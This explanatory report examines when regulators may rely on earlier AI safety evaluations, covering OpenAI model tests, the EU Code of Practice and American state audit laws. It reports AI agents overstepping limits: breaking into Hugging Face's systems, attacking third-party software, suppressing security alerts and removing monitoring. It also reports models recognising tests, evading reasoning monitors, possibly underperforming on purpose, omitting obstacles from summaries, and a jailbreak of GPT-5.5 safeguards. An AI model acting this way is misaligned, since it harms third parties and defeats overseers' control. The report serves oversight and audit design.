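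The software around a model can matter just as much. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's production harness and system instructions, both absent from the evaluation environment, cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in cyber tests more than a hundredfold, according to Muller. A reassuring test of ChatGPT would therefore have been poor evidence of how the same models would behave in OpenAI's own research environment.

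An entirely new model can do better than its predecessor on one test and worse on another, even when both tests check whether it stays within its permitted scope. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether models exceed that scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. The British AI Security Institute used simulated cyber tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a third party's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, up from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

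Both results could be right. The institute counted completed attacks, so a more capable model could score worse just by succeeding more often when it tried. The institute also found that telling the model that anything not listed was out of scope substantially reduced the behaviour. But a regulator who had accepted OpenAI's test as proof that the new model respected limits would have been badly misled about this limit.

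### GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The company had scrapped the version in between, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, that version had improved in some areas, but OpenAI had found it hard to make the model more persistent without also making it more likely to take unauthorised actions.

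The comparison below draws on OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its information about the system card, the safety report published with the model, comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its restrictions.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
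|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| Mentioning obstacles, such as a missing file | Worse in two tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse in early tests, after which OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| Signs of recognising a test | More |
| Avoiding monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |
| Exploiting recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine | Succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% |

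An average of the alignment scores could hide the omissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suite has ten tests scored out of 100. The old model scores 80 on workplace actions and 95 on each of the other nine tests, for an average of 93.5. The new model scores 92 on workplace actions and 89 on each of the two tests of whether it mentions obstacles, and its other scores are unchanged. Its average is also 93.5, but the failure rate on those two tests has more than doubled, from 5 to 11 per cent.

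Whether a change to an AI model ends reliance on an earlier finding depends on what the finding assumed. Suppose Larkfield's staff approve an agent's work by reading its summary, and an auditor judged this check effective when the summaries mentioned nearly every problem. If an update makes the summaries omit twice as many problems, the check becomes much weaker even though staff follow the same procedure. The regulator can still rely on the finding that staff read every summary, but not on the conclusion that reading them catches most problems.

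A risk category can hide a change in the same way. OpenAI placed both Astra models at Critical, its framework's highest cybersecurity level, so the large rise in successful browser attacks did not change the rating. Other evidence on cyber abilities was mixed. The testing firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz, and Infobae reports that no model solved Irregular's fifteen hardest challenges. A regulator should ask for the results behind a rating, even if the rating hasn't changed.

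On biology, OpenAI's tests showed little change, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on them as a result, deliberately or not. That is a guess, and differences between the tests might explain the disagreement just as well. In either case, a regulator could not safely apply an old finding that GPT-6 Astra fell below some level of biological danger to its successor, because the evaluators disagree about whether the successor is more dangerous.

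Mowshowitz also argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since newer models are better at recognising tests and have more ability to do harm. The point about harm seems right, but the point about recognising tests is less certain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how a test worked respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But similar scores are still weaker evidence that two models behave alike when one recognises tests more often than the other.

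OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding product, by adding instructions to it. A company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in its own agent software would not necessarily get those instructions, so a regulator should record the repair as a finding about Codex rather than about the model.

### Ways to check that a finding still applies

The simplest method is to record exactly what the evaluator tested. A developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the file that holds the model's weights. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. The record should also cover the filters, instructions, tools and settings, because the hash doesn't cover them. An outsider who can only use the model over the internet can't compute the hash and has to trust the developer or inspect its servers.

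Product names don't reliably identify which model was tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, and it published Terra's safety tests as an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Release dates can also mislead, because a model may change shortly before launch. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that when early testers criticised GPT-6.2, OpenAI said it believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers reviewed a version that customers never received.

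Published results need version records too. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the reported rate of hallucinations, or invented facts, had dropped from 4.2 to 2 per cent within hours. OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to reflect the available model. A regulator who had copied the original figure into a decision would have needed to know about the change.

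Statistical tests can help an outside auditor check whether two deployed models are the same. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the model it examined and to the one customers use, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Next, it repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets at random to see how large a difference chance would produce. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the models are probably not the same.

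*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) was an early demonstration of this kind of test. It compared 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released and found that eleven gave detectably different answers. The test doesn't show whether such a difference matters. For example, a company may have compressed the model to save money, which could be harmless or could weaken the model's refusals.

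A test like this can also miss a change that affects few requests. If an update affects one request in a thousand, an auditor who samples 500 requests has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing none that were affected. Betley and colleagues trained a version of their model that became misaligned only when the request contained a particular trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could send thousands of ordinary prompts and conclude that nothing was wrong.

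Developers also repeat a fixed set of tests on each new model, a practice programmers call regression testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing GPT-6 Astra against both jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated attacks. Repeated tests are good at detecting old faults that have come back, but they can't detect a fault that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI acknowledges that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

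They also need enough runs, because a small test may find no significant change even when the failure rate has changed. If a model's failure rate rises from 5 to 11 per cent, for example, chance could easily remain a plausible explanation for the difference after 100 runs of each version. With 500 runs of each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

A safety case makes it easier to decide what to retest. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with the evidence for each claim and the assumptions behind it. Larkfield's case on biological weapons might include these claims:

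- The model gives little useful help, assuming the weights tested in January and no scientific software.
- The filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, assuming they arrive in one of the twelve languages tested.
- Staff ban offenders within a day, assuming no more than 300 alerts a day.

Connecting the model to scientific software invalidates the assumption behind the claim about useful help, so Larkfield would have to test that claim again. It could leave the filter and the bans alone for now. But if the model's limited abilities were the main reason for calling the whole risk low, that conclusion lapses too, and Larkfield has to show that the filter and the bans are enough on their own. METR's October review of Anthropic also depended mainly on the models' limited abilities.

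Safety cases fail when an assumption that nobody wrote down stops being true. They can also weaken when a developer replaces one paragraph after each update, because every paragraph may be current without anyone having reconsidered the whole argument. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as in two earlier documents. A regulator relying on a statement like that should ask which parts of the approach differ.

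### When the model has not changed

A finding about a model's abilities can stop being true when someone learns to get more out of the same model. ARC Prize, which tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar environments, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that lets a model work as an agent. The model scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Customers and attackers can write such software too. A finding that Larkfield 4 gives no useful help with biological weapons therefore depends partly on the software the institute had in January, and the regulator should ask for a new test when much better software appears.

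A finding that a model's safeguards hold can become outdated as soon as someone discovers a better attack. The British AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert effort to find a jailbreak that worked across all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Any earlier report that those safeguards held would then have been outdated, even though OpenAI had not changed the model.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and said that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute could not properly test that version. The institute's bad result was therefore out of date, and it had no favorable result to replace it. A regulator should treat the new safeguards as untested by the institute, and ideally have the team that found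 the flaw try to break them again.

After an incident, the regulator should revisit the findings that implied it wouldn't happen. OpenAI's scope test existed only because of the Hugging Face break-in. People learned from the incident what to test for, although the weights had not become more dangerous. The same incident would be a weak reason to repeat an audit of who approves releases, for example, unless someone turned out to have ignored the approval.

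Safeguards can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Muller recounts two incidents from October 2026 that OpenAI disclosed. A coding agent whose instructions forbade Slack messages thought the ban covered automated security alerts, so it had another agent suppress notifications to OpenAI's security team. Three days later, a different agent handed a software migration to another agent and told it to preserve monitoring "as appropriate", and the receiving agent removed the monitoring.

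A change log that lists only staff-approved changes would probably have omitted both. If a regulator's decision depends on a developer's internal monitoring, the regulator should occasionally have someone set off the alarms without warning and check whether a person responds.

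## What may regulators accept under European Union law?

The clearest European rule on carrying findings forward is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. It explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", which include weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control over a model. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code must assess each risk, have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and report to the AI Office.

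The developer does not have to repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. It can skip more work if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that counts as a safe reference. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

### How the comparison works

The developer first needs a reference model. For the risk in question, that model must meet all of these conditions:

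- It went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a report to the AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference:

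1. It identifies the new model's risks and looks for ways that harm could happen. It must not foresee any that differ materially from those of the reference.
2. It runs quick, up-to-date benchmarks. The new model must not score higher on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
3. It looks for other known differences, such as new tools or weaker safeguards. None of them should be likely to increase the risk materially.

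If the developer is uncertain about the measurements or the reference model, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

A model released before July 2025 can be a reference model even if nobody assessed it under the Code. This gap matters less as time passes, because a new model that scores no higher than those older models is unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

### Which duties fall away?

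| Duty | When the developer can skip it |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | For each risk on which the model passes the comparison |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model passes |
| An updated report at least every six months | If the model passes on every risk the developer has identified |
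| A public summary of the model's report | If the model passes, though the wording leaves open whether it must pass on every risk |
| A public summary of the developer's framework | If all of the developer's models pass |

The developer must still send the AI Office a report on the model, explain how the model and its reference meet the conditions, and report serious incidents. The AI Office therefore learns that the developer has used the exemption, but the public may not.

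If the reference model loses its status, for example because it proves more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is long enough in this industry that a developer could easily replace the exempted model before the deadline.

### One model that passes and one that fails

Suppose Larkfield signed the Code, completed the full assessment of Larkfield 4 in January and sent its report to the AI Office. The January version is now a safe reference model for biological weapons risk. In December Larkfield wants to release a smaller, cheaper model, Larkfield 4 Mini. It also wants to know whether the current Larkfield 4, which it has since trained further and connected to scientific software, still counts as similarly safe. Larkfield can compare both with the January version, because comparisons under the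 Code are between individual versions of models.

| Condition | Larkfield 4 Mini | Current Larkfield 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different way for harm to happen | Larkfield foresees none | A novice could have the model operate the scientific software |
| Scores on three biology benchmarks no higher than the January version's 62, 55 and 71 | 48, 41 and 60 | 62, 54 and 71 |
| No other difference likely to increase the risk materially | Same filters and tools, and new tests show that it refuses dangerous requests as reliably | New tools and further training |
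| Result | Passes | Fails |

Larkfield can release Mini without an outside evaluation of its biological risks. It still has to make the comparison for cyberattacks and the other risks.

The current Larkfield 4 does not qualify for the exemption, even though its scores have not risen. A quick benchmark may consist of questions that the model answers without tools, so it could easily miss what the model can do with tools. A developer that looked only at the scores would wrongly exempt this version.

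Larkfield might later want to use Mini as the reference for another model. The Code probably does not allow this, because a newer reference must have completed the full assessment and Mini skipped part of it. But Samwald and colleagues do not explicitly rule it out, and the AI Office should do so. If each of six successive models scored two points higher than the one before, and Larkfield dismissed each gain as minor, the last would score twelve points above the only model that outsiders had evaluated.

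### When a developer cannot find an evaluator

A developer can also go without an outside evaluation if it searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must start the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see.

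This exemption is understandable, because few organisations can do the work. But a developer can greatly influence whether its search succeeds. It could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, then report that nobody was available. The Code limits this somewhat by requiring adequate access, time and resources for evaluators, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The AI Office could also ask to see what the developer offered and why evaluators refused.

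When the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must account for the extra uncertainty from having no outside evaluation. The Code does not specify how much weight to give that uncertainty. The developer can release the model if it still considers the risk acceptable, whereas a financial auditor who cannot get essential evidence may have to decline to give an opinion.

### When must the developer update its report?

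Each report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument for accepting the risks would no longer hold. This is close to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should lapse when their conditions stop being true. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the argument, such as:

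- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Evaluation methods have improved materially, or other evidence suggests that the assessment was materially wrong.

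The last two can apply even if nobody has changed the model, so a new way of getting better performance from Larkfield 4 could require an update.

If an update is needed because the developer deliberately changed the model, the developer must finish the new assessment and report before making the changed model available. Larkfield would probably have had to do this before customers could use Larkfield 4 with scientific software.

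A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the exemption for similarly safe models applies. The Code therefore has no absolute age limit like the one for financial auditors.

### What signing the Code proves

A signature shows that a company has promised to follow the Code. The European Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories that follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. This is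 reliance rather than recognition, because the AI Office can give weight to a company's adherence but still has to make its own decision.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code of practice, and xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed when enforcement was about to begin. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show another way that they meet them.

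### Testing by the AI Office itself

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can check a developer's claims itself, as it did when it rejected part of X's audit under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model for either of two purposes:

- to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it supplied is insufficient
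- to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts

The AI Office therefore has to start with the developer's own documents when it checks compliance, but not when it investigates a systemic risk.

The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. METR has no such protection when it works on Anthropic's computers. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if it has initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

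The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can choose them from the scientific panel or a standing list, or through a public contract. When it judges their independence, it must consider contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the Commission would have to consider those before appointing it. Under the Code, an evaluator need only be independent of the developer whose model it is testing. The Commission's stricter rule is sensible for an official investigation, but it could leave few experienced evaluators to choose from.

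The AI Office is also working on a system for scoring the qualifications and independence of the evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July. A published score would make it harder for a developer to claim that it could find no suitable evaluator.

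The known enforcement so far consists of requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Mondaq article reports that the questions on safety covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The "similarly safe" exemption affects both, so the answers may show the AI Office how developers are using the exemption.

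The Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation by early December. However, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it.

### Redundant reports or convenient exemptions?

Developers can reasonably object to repeating work that would give the AI Office no new information. If Larkfield releases five small versions of the same model, five outside evaluations of biological weapons risk would occupy scarce experts who could be testing something more dangerous. The problem gets worse if every country wants its own report. Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that companies around the world are more likely to adopt European requirements if meeting them costs less than maintaining separate assurances for each jurisdiction.

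The Code already addresses much of this objection. Besides the exemptions, developers can refer to information they have already given the AI Office, and can cover several models in one report if the assessments depend on each other. The objection is much weaker when a model has gained abilities or tools, because the earlier work did not cover them.

The opposing worry is that the developer decides first whether it qualifies for an exemption. It chooses the benchmarks, judges whether a gain is minor and decides which differences matter. The AI Office receives the justification, but the developer does not have to wait for its approval. More broadly, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds that developers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks, which makes their results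 hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers also judge what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions.

This worry is well founded, because OpenAI's own tests did not show the large gains in biology that an outside group found in GPT-6.2 Astra. There is no sign that OpenAI used the exemption for that model. But another developer with similar internal results might believe it qualified and skip the outside evaluation that could prove it wrong.

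Removing the exemption would waste evaluators' time on models like Mini. The AI Office could instead pick some exempted models at random, rerun the benchmarks and have outsiders test for the risk in question. It can already ask developers for large random samples of the answers their models gave in tests. These checks would still take staff, which the AI Office is short of.

Developers also compare their models with others when they use "marginal risk" clauses, which typically let them argue that a model adds little danger because similar models are already available. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told signatories in July that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. It would make sense to require equally good evidence for the "similarly safe" exemption.

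### Self-assessment for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses rather than the general-purpose models inside them. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, a system's use determines who must check that it meets the Act's requirements.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | The company that provides it |
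| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards or specifications that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws require, which is often a notified body |

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act. No outsider has to approve the result before the product goes on sale, although national authorities can investigate later. Certificates issued under the Act by a notified body, a private certifier like the one in the PIP case, can last up to four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products. The body can renew them after a reassessment.

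A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

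Suppose an invented company, Tarnbrook, sells software that uses Larkfield 4 to rank job applicants:

- Tarnbrook's original assessment allowed for the software to keep adjusting, within stated limits, how much weight it gives to experience. These adjustments need no new assessment.
- Tarnbrook starts selling the software to help employers decide whom to dismiss. The intended purpose has changed, so it needs a new assessment.
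- Tarnbrook replaces Larkfield 4 with a newer model. If it had not planned for this, it needs a new assessment if the change affects compliance, for example by making the rankings less accurate.

The last case is the hardest, because Tarnbrook may have to do much of the testing just to find out whether it needs a new assessment. Tarnbrook also makes that decision itself, so the worry about developers judging their own exemptions applies too.

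### How much is a sandbox report worth?

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system under a national authority's supervision before selling it. Under Article 57(7), the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results. It also provides written proof of successful activities if the company asks. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must count these documents in the company's favour and use them to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

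This is reliance rather than recognition, because the system still needs its assessment. A sandbox report should usually carry more weight than a company's own account, since a public authority supervised the work. But the report covers only what happened in the sandbox. If Tarnbrook tested its software there on applications for office jobs, the report would be weak evidence of how the software ranks nurses.

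Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. A company that leaves a sandbox in December 2026 will therefore have a report about a year old when the rules first apply, and anyone relying on it will need to find out what has changed since.

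## What may regulators accept under American state laws and federal bills?

For now, American regulators have less law to rely on than the AI Office does. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and no state requires an outside audit of a frontier developer before 2028. But Illinois has written detailed rules for its future audits, California has started to regulate the auditors, and a federal bill sets out what should happen when an earlier finding stops being true.

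California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. New York has a similar law. Neither law requires an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California officials checking whether a developer follows its framework therefore rely largely on the developer's own account and on whatever outside evaluators have chosen to publish.

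### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed the state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the Californian and New York laws and lists the audit among its main additions. The law applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its main duties begin in 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes.

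The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires each large developer to hire a third party for a compliance audit every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements on frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but does not set a maximum level of risk.

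The auditor may still have to look at some evidence about danger, because the same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkfield announces that Larkfield 4 gives no useful help with biological weapons, an auditor can hardly confirm that Larkfield has complied without asking what the announcement was based on. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor only has to decide whether Larkfield had decent grounds for its claim, which is much easier than deciding whether the claim is true.

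The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power
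- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of those involved, their conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature

The law gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It does not mention interviews with staff or use of the model. An auditor could reasonably argue that these are necessary, but an uncooperative developer could reply that an interview is not a "material".

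The state gets less access than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if officials ask to see the report, the developer may make the same redactions, but it must describe and justify them and keep the full text. Another clause exempts any unredacted reports that officials hold from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some. But the audit rules don't entitle officials to an unredacted report, which is a serious weakness.

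An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the engrossed text, set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer could incur them by skipping the audit or failing to follow its own framework. A bad audit report was not a violation, though the attorney general could use it to decide what to investigate.

### What are "generally accepted auditing standards" for AI?

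Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules were not written for auditing AI developers. The choice of rules affects how much old evidence an auditor can reuse.

- An auditor might apply the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' standards for private companies. Their rule on old control tests resembles ISA 330's, so the auditor could carry some tests forward, though not for significant risks.
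- An auditor might instead follow the PCAOB's stricter rules for listed companies, which require fresh evidence every year on controls that people operate.
- An auditor might read the phrase loosely, as sound professional practice for the subject at hand. Accountants have separate standards for reports on matters other than financial statements, and these may fit a check against a statute better.

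On any of these readings, an annual audit need not repeat every test. But the auditor should test the safeguards against biological weapons each time. Illinois could prevent many disputes by publishing its own reading before 2028.

Auditors can rely on an earlier finding only if someone has kept the evidence for it. To protect secrets, Illinois lets developers stop auditors from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from the building. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but the audit rules do not require anyone to keep the evidence behind it. A new audit firm might then receive last year's conclusions without the tests that supported them. Developers could protect their secrets just as well by keeping the old working papers in a locked room at their office, where the next auditor could read them.

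### When a federal audit would do instead

Section 17 of the Illinois law is the closest thing in American AI law to recognition. It tells the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that a developer can follow instead of the state's rules. Whatever the agency designates must meet these conditions:

- Its rules on reporting serious incidents are substantially equivalent to Illinois's, or stricter.
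- It aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways.
- It requires independent audits of the developer's risk assessment and incident reporting, under rules at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

A developer must declare that it wants to use this route. Illinois then treats it as complying to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and treats a breach of that standard as a breach of Illinois law. The agency compares the two sets of rules once and does not reassess each developer. It must update its guidance if the federal rules stop qualifying, which addresses the risk that the federal authority quietly lowers its standards.

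The agency has little to designate now because no federal statute requires such audits. Section 17 covers only federal rules. A developer that had undergone a thorough European assessment could show it to its Illinois auditor as evidence but could not submit it in place of the audit.

### California starts with the auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets rules for auditors more generally. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

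The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency must consider applicants' technical staff, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and decide how to suspend or remove an IVO, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO will report every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but SB 813 does not require it to send the state its findings about particular models.

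Under section 8898.1(h), the agency must avoid duplicated work where practicable. It can allow the use of reports, assessments or audits "prepared to satisfy substantially similar requirements", as long as they also satisfy California's. The clause applies only to the requirements of section 8898.1, which mostly concern how an organisation becomes an IVO and keeps that status, so it is not a general permission to accept old audits of AI models. For example, an evaluator that had recently passed an accreditation review might submit that review as proof that it handles conflicts of interest properly. The government institute's January report on Larkfield 4 would be useful here mainly as a sample of the institute's work.

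The clause also sets no age limit for the report and doesn't require checking whether anything has changed since. The agency should add both conditions when it writes its criteria, because an accreditation review from 2024 proves little about an evaluator whose best biologists left in 2025.

An earlier version of the bill would have had a new commission set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. The final law has neither standard, so California will be able to decide who is qualified to assess a model before it has set the level of safety the model should meet.

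AB 1405 will be more useful to anyone who has to read an audit. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the agency. Each report must state the audit's scope and limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so a later auditor or regulator has a reasonable chance of checking those results. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the full text.

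The independence rules are sensible but have some gaps. Auditors can't assess their own work, or assign anyone to the audit who had a material role in its subject while employed by the company in the previous 12 months. They also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes to work at Larkfield can apply as soon as the report is finished.

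Registration does little to show that an auditor is competent, because the agency does not test for competence. To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, a short description of its services, its certifications and an account of its procedures. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their own profession's standards, which include strong requirements for independence but do not cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

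These laws make more sense as preparation for future audit requirements. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### What is an audit worth in court?

Suppose someone uses Larkfield 4 in an attack, and the victims sue Larkfield. Larkfield points out that an IVO had audited its safeguards. Under Section 8898.4(b) of SB 813, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case.

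The jury can therefore hear about the audit and the victims can challenge it, which makes this reliance rather than recognition. The victims might show that the auditor examined the model before Larkfield retrained it, or that Larkfield ignored the auditor's advice.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a very different early version of the bill, which gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model. That would have forced courts to recognise the certificate and given developers a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. The Gujarat factories had a much weaker incentive, and their auditors still produced many false passes.

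The final rule gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, since a good one does no more than help their defence. That drawback seems worth accepting, because lawmakers who want more audits can require them, as Illinois has.

### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require a compliance audit of large developers and an additional adequacy assessment for the largest.

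A large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its framework. A developer counts as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The audit rules mostly match Illinois's, with some improvements. The auditor would get timely access to staff and systems as well as documents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not pass the audit by writing an empty one. A developer that redacts its published audit report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.

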